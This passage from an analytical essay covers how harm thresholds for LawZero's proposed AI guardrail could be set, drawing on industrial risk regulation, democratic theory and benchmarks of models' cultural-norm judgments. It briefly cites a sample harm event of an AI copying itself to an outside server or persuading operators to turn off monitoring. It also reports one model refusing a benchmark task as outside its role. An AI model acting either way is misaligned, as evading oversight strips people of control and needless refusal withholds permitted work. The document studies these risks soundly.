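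Permanent political domination raises a similar problem. One of LawZero's sample harm events is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor "beyond a specified threshold". The actor can be the AI, a company or a government. Hardly anyone wants a tyrant to rule the world forever, but societies would still disagree about where to set the threshold. China's constitution makes the leadership of the Communist Party a defining feature of the country's socialism. A designer who wrote H as "one party rules and no lawful process can remove it" would class that arrangement as a catastrophe.

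Her guardrail would also do very little in China, because H would be true whether or not the AI answered. Δ, the rise in log-odds that the guardrail checks, would therefore be about zero. If she wrote H as "someone seizes power unlawfully", the guardrail would protect a dictatorship from a democratic uprising as well as an elected government from a coup. Adding "permanently" would restrict H to the worst cases, but the predictor would then have to forecast politics over centuries, and nobody could check the forecast.

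People who agree completely about an event can also disagree about whether to risk it. An AI-run research programme might be expected to save a million lives a year through new medicines, but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing a pathogen that kills 80 million people. The expected loss is 80,000 lives a year, less than a twelfth of the expected gain, yet many people would still refuse to run the programme.

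*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes three kinds of rule that regulators use for such decisions. An equity-based rule sets a maximum risk that nobody should have to bear, whatever the benefits. A utility-based rule compares the benefits of reducing a risk with the cost. A technology-based rule requires the best available controls. The research programme might fail the equity-based rule but pass the utility-based one, and also the technology-based one if its laboratories had state-of-the-art containment. LawZero's guardrail is closest to the equity-based rule, since its formula has no term for benefits. The designer could add the deaths that new medicines would have prevented to H, but then withholding an answer would no longer be the cautious option.

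In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues note that some operators may deploy a dangerous superintelligence because they judge the profit worth the risk, and that a few people would like AI to replace humanity. So not quite everyone agrees even about extinction. The paper invokes the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when a possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. The principle is a reason to reject the operators' gamble, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for the guardrail.

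### One in ten thousand or one in a million

Governments already set numerical limits on the risk of death from industrial sites. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should face from an activity imposed "in the wider interest of society". For workers the figure is 1 in 1,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the upper and lower levels, a company must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE describes the figures as guidelines to apply with common sense, and says that what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another.

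The Dutch limit is a hundred times lower and legally binding. In notes to a draft regulation, the Dutch State Secretary for Infrastructure and Water Management (2024) explains that authorities may not allow homes, schools or other vulnerable buildings where the calculated yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in a million. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, a guide from the Dutch public-safety institute NIPV, the calculation assumes an unprotected person who never leaves the spot. Someone who spends a tenth of the year there faces about a tenth of the calculated risk.

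Say an AI agent runs a chemical plant where a neighbour's yearly risk of death is 1 in 2 million. These are the largest increases each limit would allow:

| | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on yearly risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 (guideline) | 1 in 1,000,000 (binding at vulnerable buildings) |
| Largest permitted increase | 200-fold | 2-fold |
| The same increase as Δ | 5.3 | 0.7 |
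| Share for each of 10,000 equally risky decisions a year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

From the same starting point, the two limits on Δ always differ by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. But the permitted Δ changes with the starting risk, so no fixed α, the guardrail's threshold for a single answer, can reproduce either country's rule. The designer would also need to set an absolute cap on P(H) and divide the yearly allowance among the agent's decisions, as in the last row. Bengio and colleagues suggest log-odds budgets of this kind and leave the details to future work.

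Their formulas also replace any probability below a small number ε with ε itself, to avoid infinite log-odds. If ε were 1 in a million, an action that raised the risk from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 million would have a Δ of zero. The designer therefore has to set ε well below the smallest risk she cares about, and the predictor has to be accurate at that level, which is very hard to test.

The hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference between the two countries. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) found that the two systems led to very similar levels of risk and uses of land, despite their different legal histories. The British duty to keep reducing risks that are already below the limit probably explains much of this similarity. For example, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical sites until HSE withdrew it, valued preventing one death at about £1.65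 million in 2008. It also mentioned a proposal that, where risks were just below the limit, companies should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

If a plant has 1,000 neighbours who each face a 1 in 20,000 risk of being killed by it each year, one of them will die every 20 years on average. A safety valve that halves the risk would save 0.025 lives a year, worth about £41,000. If British practice requires the company to spend up to ten times that benefit, it would have to install the valve unless it cost more than about £410,000 a year. The Netherlands wouldn't allow the homes to be there, because the risk is 50 times its limit. A British guardrail that copied only the figure of 1 in 10,000 wouldn't require the valve, because the risk is already below that figure, so it would be far laxer than British practice.

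Even a binding limit depends on the model used to estimate the risk. When the Dutch government planned to update its official risk software, consultants recalculated the danger zones around 59 companies. The zones grew at 19 of them, and one vulnerable building fell inside a zone that had previously excluded it, although neither the plant nor the building had changed.

### How much rarer should a larger disaster be?

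Regulators treat catastrophes, which kill many people at once, separately from the risk to each individual. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It derived this figure from the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

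The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that European practice had converged on stricter figures. The limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for an accident with one death, and it falls by a factor of 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. The limit for 50 deaths is therefore 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure.

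To extend the British criterion to other sizes of accident, HSE assumed that the limit falls by a factor of ten for each tenfold rise in deaths. The two rules then diverge quickly:

| Deaths | British criterion, extended | European practice, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion |

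Neither regulator meant its rule to cover an event that kills a million people, and HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. But anyone designing a guardrail against catastrophe has to choose a figure for million-death events, and these two methods give figures that differ by a factor of ten million.

The two rules reflect different values. Under the British extension, the number of deaths multiplied by the permitted frequency is always 0.01 a year, so a death counts the same in a small accident as in a huge one. Under the steeper rule, a single disaster that kills 1,000 people counts as much worse than 1,000 separate deaths. HSE's guidance notes that research had questioned building this aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and HSE preferred to use expected deaths. Using expected deaths seems defensible for chemical plants, because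 the rest of the country can rebuild after an accident. It is less convincing for a disaster that destroys hospitals, governments and food supplies as well as killing people, because the survivors would lose what they need to recover.

### One lax country

There is a good case for letting each country set its own limit for chemical plants, since most of the people at risk live nearby and share a government with the company. A pandemic, however, spreads to people in other countries who had no say in the limit.

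Suppose ten countries each have an AI-run laboratory that could release the pathogen described earlier, which kills 80 million people, or about 1% of the world's population. Nine countries allow a yearly risk of 1 in a million, and the tenth allows 1 in 1,000. If the risks are independent and each laboratory runs right up to its limit, the yearly chance of a pandemic is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁹ × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00101

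or about 1 in 990. The lax country accounts for 99% of it. If the other nine closed their laboratories altogether, the chance would fall only to 1 in 1,000. If the tenth country adopted their limit, it would fall to 1 in 100,000. Over 50 years, that is the difference between a 5% chance of a pandemic and a 0.05% chance.

A resident of any of the nine strict countries faces a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 from the tenth country's laboratory. That is ten times the Dutch limit for a chemical plant near a home, and the Dutch parliament couldn't reduce that risk by passing a stricter law.

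The lax country needn't be reckless or have unusual values. Suppose it has 1% of the world's population, and its laboratory saves 5,000 lives a year, all of them at home. The expected toll of the pandemic is 80,000 deaths a year worldwide, but only 800 of those are among its own citizens. A government that honestly weighs the harms and benefits to its own people will keep the laboratory open, even though the expected deaths worldwide are sixteen times the number of lives it saves.

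Following the norms of the people affected worked reasonably well for the debt collector, but here it means following everybody's norms. The strictest country could decide. That was a poor rule for offensive jokes because it would block so much, but few ordinary requests affect the chance of a pandemic, so a strict worldwide limit would make little difference to most users. But it would lead to 5,000 more deaths a year in the tenth country, whose government could fairly ask the others to share their medicines in return.

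A worldwide limit also has to cover the combined risk from all countries. If 195 countries each allowed a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the total would be about 1 in 5,000. Governments would therefore have to agree on a figure for the whole world and then divide it among countries. This is the clearest case for a universal standard, but it requires a shared probability, which is harder to find in treaties or surveys than a shared list of harms.

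### Agreement in words

Scientists and governments have started to agree on general principles. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released during the United Nations General Assembly. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and to enforce them. It left the choice of limits to governments.

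The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that President Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account of the talks included a call to keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

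At the end of the same month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office explains in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

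Rival governments now use the same phrase, so a developer could reasonably put loss of human control on a universal list, but she would still have to define "control". It could mean that a person approves every action, that a person can stop the system at any time, or only that some institution sets its goals. LawZero's more specific sample event covers actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system, such as copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. Governments could adopt something like this, although they might disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

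These statements also contain no probabilities. "Always" suggests a limit of zero, but a guardrail with that limit would block every action, because no predictor can justifiably put the chance of disaster at zero. Two governments could both promise to keep AI under human control while one accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control and the other accepted 1 in a billion. As with the laboratories, the higher limit would determine the risk for both.

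The phrase also doesn't specify which humans have control. A ruler who alone can direct or shut down a nationwide surveillance system has kept it under human control in every sense above. A guardrail whose H comes from these statements could stop an AI from seizing power but would let it help a person do so.

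## Can current AI systems tell universal norms from local ones?

A guardrail can apply a harm standard only if the system behind it can identify the relevant norms. The system must not treat the ban on torture as a regional custom if the standard is a shared core of universal norms, and a local standard requires it to identify the places where a clock is considered a bad gift. Since late 2025, researchers have published several tests of this ability, all on chatbots or safety filters. None covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

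### Three mistakes about whom a norm binds

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,323 norms for their benchmark, *SCOPEBENCH*, and labelled each one universal or specific. The 975 universal norms include the ban on torture. The 2,348 specific norms come from 49 countries and include the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice in China, where the gesture recalls a funeral rite.

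A model can misjudge a norm's scope in three ways. In *scope inflation*, it treats a local norm as binding on everyone, for example by telling a Brazilian that nobody should stand chopsticks in rice. In *scope deflation*, it treats a universal norm as local, as if only some cultures had reason to reject torture. In *scope displacement*, it assigns a local norm to the wrong country.

The researchers tested 21 models. In the simplest format, a model read a norm without its source and labelled it universal or specific. No model labelled more than 7.6% of the specific norms universal, but the share of universal norms labelled specific ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. The pattern reversed in another format, which named one country at a time and asked whether the norm was specifically tied to that country's culture. No model tied more than 1.8% of the universal norms to a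 country, but Llama 4 Maverick extended 33% of the specific norms to at least one country other than the recorded source. A multiple-choice format produced both errors.

The last test looked at how models respond to errors. GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements, each containing one of the three errors, and the models said whether each statement was accurate. GPT-5.5 then classed their responses as appropriate, evasive or harmful. A response was harmful if the model accepted the error or replaced it with another. The share of harmful responses ranged from 29% for o3-mini to 51% for DeepSeek-V3. This range excludes Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task on the grounds that its job was software development.

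| Model | Universal norms labelled specific | Specific norms labelled universal | Specific norms extended to another country | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.2% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% | 3.4% | 10.7% | 38.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5% | 3.1% | 33.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.9% | 1.1% | 8.6% | 44.5% |
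| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3% | 7.4% | 15.1% | 51.2% |

Models that classified norms accurately were no less likely to give harmful responses in the last test. Six Llama and Mistral models labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly, compared with 94% for human annotators on a sample of 100. Yet each of the six gave harmful responses to between 40% and 42% of the statements. GPT-4.1, the least accurate classifier, gave slightly fewer harmful responses than any of them. Across the 21 models, the correlation between accuracy and harmful responses was only 0.09, so a developer can't predict how a system will respond to users by asking it to label norms.

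However, a response can count as "harmful" in this test without hurting anybody. About 63% of o3-mini's harmful responses came from displacement statements, which assign a custom to a neighbouring country. Without those statements, the rates of harmful responses range from about 18% to 37%. Some of the responses counted as displacement errors may also be correct. People in both Indonesia and Malaysia avoid handing things over with the left hand, so if the benchmark records the custom as Indonesian, a model that accepts it as Malaysian is marked wrong despite being correct.

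Shared customs could also inflate the 33% figure. All 21 models over-extended norms to neighbouring countries more often than to distant ones, which fits this explanation. But Llama 4 Maverick also extended 21% of the specific norms to at least one of two countries in other parts of the world. Human annotators over-extended only 8% of norms to any other country, so the model does seem to over-extend norms.

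The models did worst on deflation statements, giving harmful responses to between 44% and 87% of them. To create these statements, Liang and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to present a universal norm as if it came from one culture or were unique to it, without making the mistake obvious. An example might be "Norwegians believe that nobody should be tortured, in keeping with their tradition of fairness". A model that calls this accurate has agreed with a claim about Norwegians, but it hasn't said that torture is acceptable elsewhere, and the test doesn't show that it would help anyone commit torture.

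### Where the labels come from

Only 176 of the 975 universal norms come from human-rights instruments, including 29 from the Universal Declaration. Another 647 come from safety and ethics benchmarks, with the rest from medical ethics and psychologists' lists of values. The benchmark norms include 156 everyday rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote for Social Chemistry 101, and such rules can be good advice without binding everyone.

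Liang and colleagues label a norm universal if it binds people whatever their culture, but their prompt asks whether a norm "applies broadly across most human societies". For example, the convention on discrimination against women requires equal rights for husbands and wives, but many societies don't practise them, and some governments have entered reservations. A model that labels such a norm specific may be describing the world correctly, but the benchmark would count its answer as deflation. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout may therefore partly reflect how each model interpreted the question.

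The benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases. Three annotators reviewed each of 4,345 candidate norms and its proposed label, and the researchers discarded the 23.5% endorsed by fewer than two annotators. Many of the discarded norms concerned hospitality, religious diets or respect for family, where a widely shared value takes a local form. All three annotators endorsed 97% of the norms that remained.

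Discarding disputed norms makes sense for a test that needs an answer key. But developers need a harm standard mainly for disputed cases, and a joke about a prophet would probably have divided the annotators. A model that scores 98% has done well only on norms that people find easy to sort.

Using GPT-5.5 both to write the statements and to judge the responses could have favoured models that resemble it. As a check, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-3 each judged 10,500 of the responses again. The ranking of the models barely changed, and no model's harmful-response rate moved by more than 5.8 percentage points. This largely settles the worry about judging, but not about the statements, which were all in English and all reflect what one model generated as plausible mistakes.

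### Noticing a taboo in the middle of a task

People more often mention a plan that will offend somebody while asking a chatbot for help with something else than ask it whether a norm is universal. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such plans. For each of ten countries, native speakers helped select 20 local sensitivities and five scenarios for each sensitivity. In an example from Türkiye, the user wants help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful there.

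When a short question centred on a sensitive act, ten leading models recognised the problem 83% of the time on average. When the same act was a minor detail in a longer request, the average fell to 50%, and every model did worse. On the longer requests, models averaged about 70% for the United States but below 40% for India and Türkiye. Language may explain some of this gap, because the researchers used only one language per country, and models did better on the non-European countries when the prompts were in English.

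Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two of the best classifiers in ScopeBench, flagged only 12% and 14% of the sensitivities here. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 76%. Choi's team also tested 27 models built for particular countries, some of them very small, and most scored below 15%.

Some models that didn't mention the taboo may still have had the relevant knowledge. A Turkish friend helping to plan a party might also let a remark about bread pass. The fall from 83% to 50% suggests that the models often had the knowledge but didn't use it or didn't rate it as worth mentioning. In either case, a user who is about to insult his hosts gets no warning.

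*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) separates safety from cultural appropriateness. Its 6,448 prompts cover Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, and each pairs a short question with a picture. One shows a clock with the question "Should I gift this?" A reply encouraging the gift is safe but would be inappropriate in a Chinese cultural setting. Another prompt involves packing an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in most countries but illegal in Singapore.

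Raters judged safety within each place's legal and social context, so breaking a purely local law could make an answer unsafe, as the e-cigarette example shows. The safety score therefore doesn't measure universal harm. A developer who wanted to use these scores for a shared core would have to separate out the local offences.

The early results cover three unnamed models. An automated panel of judges scored their answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse answers. In all 42 combinations of model, country and language, the answers scored worse for appropriateness than for safety, partly because the benchmark's writers were looking for cultural problems. One model's answers to the Urdu prompts scored 0.12 for safety and 0.88 for appropriateness. A test of safety alone would have missed most of the problems in those answers.

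The exact figures are uncertain. Many of the grades based on these scores ranged from good to poor depending on which judge the researchers used. On the models with the fewest violations, the panel missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human raters had found, so a guardrail that performed like this would let most of them through.

Human raters also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. The Singaporean raters came from Malay and Tamil groups, with none from the country's Chinese majority. A panel like this might see nothing wrong with the clock, and its agreement may reveal little about Singapore as a whole.

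### How safety filters handle disputed cases

The closest thing to a guardrail today is a safety filter, a model that labels prompts or answers as safe or harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested 20 of these filters on material from seven Southeast Asian countries. The filters did well on prompts that merely mentioned local festivals, landmarks or public figures when the user's intention was clear. They did much worse on requests for content that encouraged people to break a local norm or taught them how.

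The filters scored an average of about 36 points lower on those requests than on general safety prompts, both in English and in the local languages. Much of the drop may come from how the score is calculated. It runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well a filter ranks harmful items above the rest, but a filter that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of items that are harmful. Of the general prompts, 58% were harmful, compared with only 22% of the culturally specific ones, so a filter guessing at random would also score about 36 points lower on the culturally specific prompts.

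The results for answers are better evidence than those for prompts because the harmful shares were much closer, at 42% and 38%. The average score still fell by 21 points, so the filters seem to have trouble with local norms, though less than the larger figure suggests.

Four annotators labelled each of these prompts and answers as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" covered material that might upset some people, as well as anything on which the annotators had no clear majority. For example, some annotators found criticism of Thailand's royal family acceptable, while others found it unsafe. Just over half of the culturally specific prompts were labelled sensitive. Since the filters could output only "safe" or "harmful", the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. This is reasonable, because a careful answer can deal with a delicate question, but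 a different decision about these disputed cases would have changed every filter's score.

Tasawong and colleagues expected filters to give sensitive items mid-range scores. The three they examined usually rated an item clearly safe or clearly harmful. This is worrying if the filters had no information about the dispute. But a mid-range score would also be a poor estimate of risk, for the same reason that the pooled labels about the clock were.

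Developers commonly block anything that scores above 0.5, but in these tests two specialised filters best balanced missed harms against false alarms at a threshold of about 0.1. Their scores evidently weren't reliable probabilities, so anyone who wants to enforce a limit of 1 in 10,000 will need a far better calibrated system.

One way to apply a local standard is to tell the filter to consider the norms of the country concerned. This seems to help only when the model already knows those norms. On prompts in local languages, the instruction raised the score of a model with extensive Southeast Asian training data by 7.3 points but lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o by 2.7 and 1.5 points.

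### Training on global and local harms

In an earlier project, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model about both kinds of harm. They had native speakers of eight languages write roughly 7,400 harmful prompts and label each one global or local. The global prompts included a question about how many detergent capsules would kill someone, and the local ones included a Filipino question about why the Badjao, an Indigenous group, shouldn't receive an education.

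The researchers then trained a small model to prefer safer answers and tested it in six of the languages. Training on local examples alone cut harmful answers to global prompts by 78%, compared with 66% for global examples alone. Local examples also worked better on local prompts, cutting harmful answers by 71% compared with 59%. Compared with training on global examples alone, training on both kinds did no better on global prompts and about the same on local ones.

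These results suggest that a developer can address local harms without sacrificing protection against widely recognised ones. They don't show that the model learned where a norm applies, because "local" here means that a person needs local knowledge to recognise the harm, as in the example about the Badjao. Denying children an education because of their ethnicity violates international human-rights law, so someone who knows who the Badjao are can object to the question under a shared core.

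Human raters found about twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4, which had judged the main experiments. For the model trained on both kinds of harm, GPT-4 rated 14% of a sample of answers as harmful, while people rated 31% as harmful. Both found a large improvement over the untrained model, so the training probably worked. But a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have badly underestimated the remaining harm.

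### What each standard requires of a model

A developer who adopts a shared core can list the harms herself, so the system doesn't have to work out which norms are universal. ScopeBench's deflation errors therefore matter less than they first appear to, though they would matter a great deal if she wrote H as "someone violates a universal norm" and left the model to interpret it. Even with a fixed list, the system has to recognise a listed harm in its local form. Aakanksha and colleagues' training results are encouraging on this point. Choi and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because their models often overlooked a local detail that they could recognise when it was the main subject.

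A population distribution must accurately show how judgments differ between groups, but models seem to make people look too similar. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 language-culture pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini produced morals close in meaning to the human ones, and human evaluators preferred the models' morals. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values.

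Drawing a moral from a story is different from judging harm, so this evidence is only suggestive. The same tendency in a guardrail would mainly hurt minorities. In the cable example, a model that underestimated differences might halve the fourth population's figure for the hillside. That would bring the weighted mean below the limit, so the guardrail would allow the trench, and a limited veto for figures above 0.5 wouldn't stop it. The result would be wrong even if the developer had chosen a fair rule and fair weights.

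The local standard demands the most of AI systems, and current models look least ready for it. A system has to identify the place and its norms, then detect when a request breaks one. Models failed at the last step about half the time in XL-SafetyBench, and more often in India and Türkiye. They also applied some norms to countries where those norms may not apply, so users could face restrictions with no basis in local law or custom. Developers could supply written local rules instead of relying on the model's training, which would help with an e-cigarette ban but less with unwritten customs like those students reported in *Going PLACES*.

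Better models may close many of these gaps, but they can't remove disagreement among the people whose judgments are treated as the correct answers. When raters in the same country disagree as much as those in India, Pakistan and Taiwan did, a model that matches one group of them will contradict another.

### From chatbots to a Scientist AI

Nobody has tested a Scientist AI in any of these ways, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would behave like a chatbot. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, which can reward agreeing with a user's false statement about a custom. LawZero's predictor would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and would treat web pages about a country's customs as statements that people made, not as facts.

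The guardrail's task also differs from the one Liang and colleagues tested, which was to identify whom a norm applies to. A guardrail starts from an H that people have already written. If H is "the gift seriously insults its recipient", the predictor has to forecast how the father in Taipei will react, but it doesn't have to judge whether the norm against clocks is universal.

A guardrail could be better than a chatbot at noticing problems because it checks every answer for harm. In Choi's tests, models recognised far more taboos when the sensitive act was the main subject than when it was a passing detail, so a guardrail's performance might be closer to 83% than to 50%. But a general H doesn't mention bread or clocks, so the predictor would still have to find the relevant detail on its own.

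A predictor that learns from text would probably also know less about places with little written material, and an honest predictor can't foresee that something will be taken as an insult if nothing in its data reveals the taboo. It could at least report its uncertainty, which the filters in Southeast Asia mostly failed to do. Replacing the chatbot with a predictor wouldn't settle the disputed cases either, since someone would still have to decide whether criticism of a king belongs in H.

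To test this directly, researchers would give the predictor several fixed definitions of H and a set of proposed actions in different places, then compare its probabilities with what happened. If it gives each of a set of gifts a 40% chance of insulting the recipient, about 40% of the recipients should feel insulted, and this should hold in Lagos, Lahore and Leeds alike. The researchers would need to include norms that people disagree about and report the results separately for each group. They would also need to test actions, because XL-SafetyBench covers only single text replies, whereas an agent can send an offensive gift before anyone has read its plan.

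## Who may choose the reference population?

Before any system can learn how a population judges harm, someone has to choose the population. A developer could make that choice herself, but people who dislike the resulting rules will ask what gave her the right. She could instead put the choice to a vote, which sounds fairer, but she would still have to decide who may vote.

### Voting on who votes

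Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) describes it as a regress. A democracy needs a rule about who takes part. If another democratic body chooses that rule, that body needs its own membership rule, which a further body would have to choose, and so on. Suppose a company wants the public to decide whether its chatbot may joke about prophets. It could ask its users, all American adults or everyone in the world, and these electorates might give different answers. If it holds a vote to choose among them, it has to pick an electorate for that vote too.

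The philosopher Robert Goodin rejects the view that democratic theory sets no requirements for who belongs to the electorate. He pointed out in 2007 that, on this view, we couldn't violate democratic principles however we drew up the electorate. He called this result "powerfully permissive", as Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) note in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*. In *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), he objects that the view makes a community in which one person in a thousand can vote no less democratic than one in which every adult can.

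Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think the regress is a less serious problem than it seems. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, imposes a rule that everyone may speak and vote on equal terms. The people then discuss a question and vote unanimously. Their decision is democratic, although they never voted on the rule and might have rejected it. By the same reasoning, a company could choose the first electorate without making every later decision undemocratic. But the monarch hands over power, which a company might not do, and the argument doesn't establish which electorate the company should choose.

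### Affected or subjected?

One answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It explains why it is wrong for a country to build a nuclear power station beside its border without asking the neighbours. Goodin argues that "affected" has to cover anyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. Otherwise we couldn't say who should vote until we knew the result, since the power station affects the neighbours only if the voters approve it. He concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything.

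Goodin sees little problem with including people who have nothing at stake. If people vote purely on their interests, the unaffected will vote at random and cancel each other out. That assumption fits disputes about harm poorly, because people often have strong views about conduct that will never affect them. Someone who will never meet a gay couple may still want a guardrail to treat advice for gay couples as harmful. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad reading of the principle as the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose.

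The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone bound by a rule. Miller defends it on grounds of personal autonomy. Laws backed by force shape a person's life and expose her to domination, and a vote gives her some protection. An interest in the outcome usually gives someone only a claim to have that interest considered fairly. Job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee.

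This principle can also apply across borders. A chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024) points out that many states now claim the right to prosecute foreigners for planning terrorism abroad, so their laws bind people everywhere. It argues that living close together was only ever a rough sign of how much people's actions affect one another, and is now a poor one. Miller replies that a law which could only hypothetically apply to someone doesn't shape her life, and that states should mostly stop making such laws.

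Miller's reply suggests that when the people deciding don't match the people concerned, we can apply the decision in fewer places or to fewer questions instead of adding voters. A company that has consulted only Estonians could use the results for a chatbot in Estonian schools. It would need a worldwide consultation only for rules it meant to apply worldwide.

### Developers, governments, users and bystanders

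Neither principle gives a developer's staff more say than anyone else. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make them authorities on whether public shaming is a harm. Americans seem to agree. In a survey of 51,993 people that Anthropic (2026) published, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts.

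An elected government has a good claim under the all-subjected principle to set rules for AI within its territory, because residents have to obey its laws and can vote it out. The claim is much weaker for a government that nobody can remove, and it doesn't extend to people abroad.

Users have their own claim to a say, since a guardrail restricts them whenever it blocks a request. But the all-subjected principle can exclude people the agent affects. In the debt-collection example, the guardrail binds the lender, who uses the agent, but not the borrower, whom the agent plans to shame in front of her brother. The all-affected principle includes both the borrower and her brother. A defender of the all-subjected principle could answer that the agent has power over the borrower, so she is subject to the rules that govern it. This is convincing if the agent can freeze her bank account, but less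 so if it can only send a message.

People in the borrower's position rarely get a say. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts and practitioners. Its list of the field's main gaps includes the lack of ways for the communities most affected by AI harms to take part.

Miller's distinction between consideration and a vote is useful here because a harm standard has to settle both whose injuries count and whose judgments define an injury. The borrower's humiliation can count in H even if she had no part in writing H. Consideration is enough when everyone would recognise the injury, as with a broken arm, but not when the people writing H don't see public shaming as an injury.

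Humanity as a whole is the natural electorate for a risk such as an engineered pandemic, which could kill anyone. The all-affected principle would add people who aren't born yet. Goodin notes that they can't vote, and considers appointing guardians to represent them, as courts do for children who inherit property. A guardian could argue fairly confidently against a small yearly chance of extinction, but would have much more trouble guessing what people in 2200 will find offensive.

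If nobody chooses a reference population, the people who wrote the training text become it by default. English accounts for more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web that many developers use, while Hindi, with more than half a billion speakers, accounts for about 0.2%. Neither principle singles out these writers. They wrote for other purposes, many are dead, and they don't exercise any control. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) notes that developers include people's text without giving them a meaningful say in how the system behaves. The developer decides which text to keep, so leaving the matter to the training data is also her choice.

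### What a sampling rule changes

Even someone who wants to consult all of humanity has to decide how to count it. These are rough shares of the total weight under different rules:

| Rule | China and India | Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 35% | 19% | 4% |
| One vote for each UN member state | 1% | 28% | 0.5% |
| One vote for each internet user | 34% | 11% | 5% |
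| American adults only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

China and India have over a third of the world's people but would have 2 of 193 votes if each UN member state had one. In a sample of 1,000 people drawn by population, about 350 would come from those two countries and probably none from Estonia. If each state had an equal share of the sample, about five would come from Estonia and ten from China and India together. Equal shares protect small nations, but they give a Chinese citizen a tiny fraction of an Estonian's influence. The choice of method might decide whether a rule against insulting the dead passes.

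Weighting by internet use hardly changes the combined share of China and India, but it cuts Africa's by almost half. A company might defend this weighting by arguing that people online are more likely to use its product. But it would give less weight to offline people whom AI systems still affect, for instance when a bank uses one to assess loan applications.

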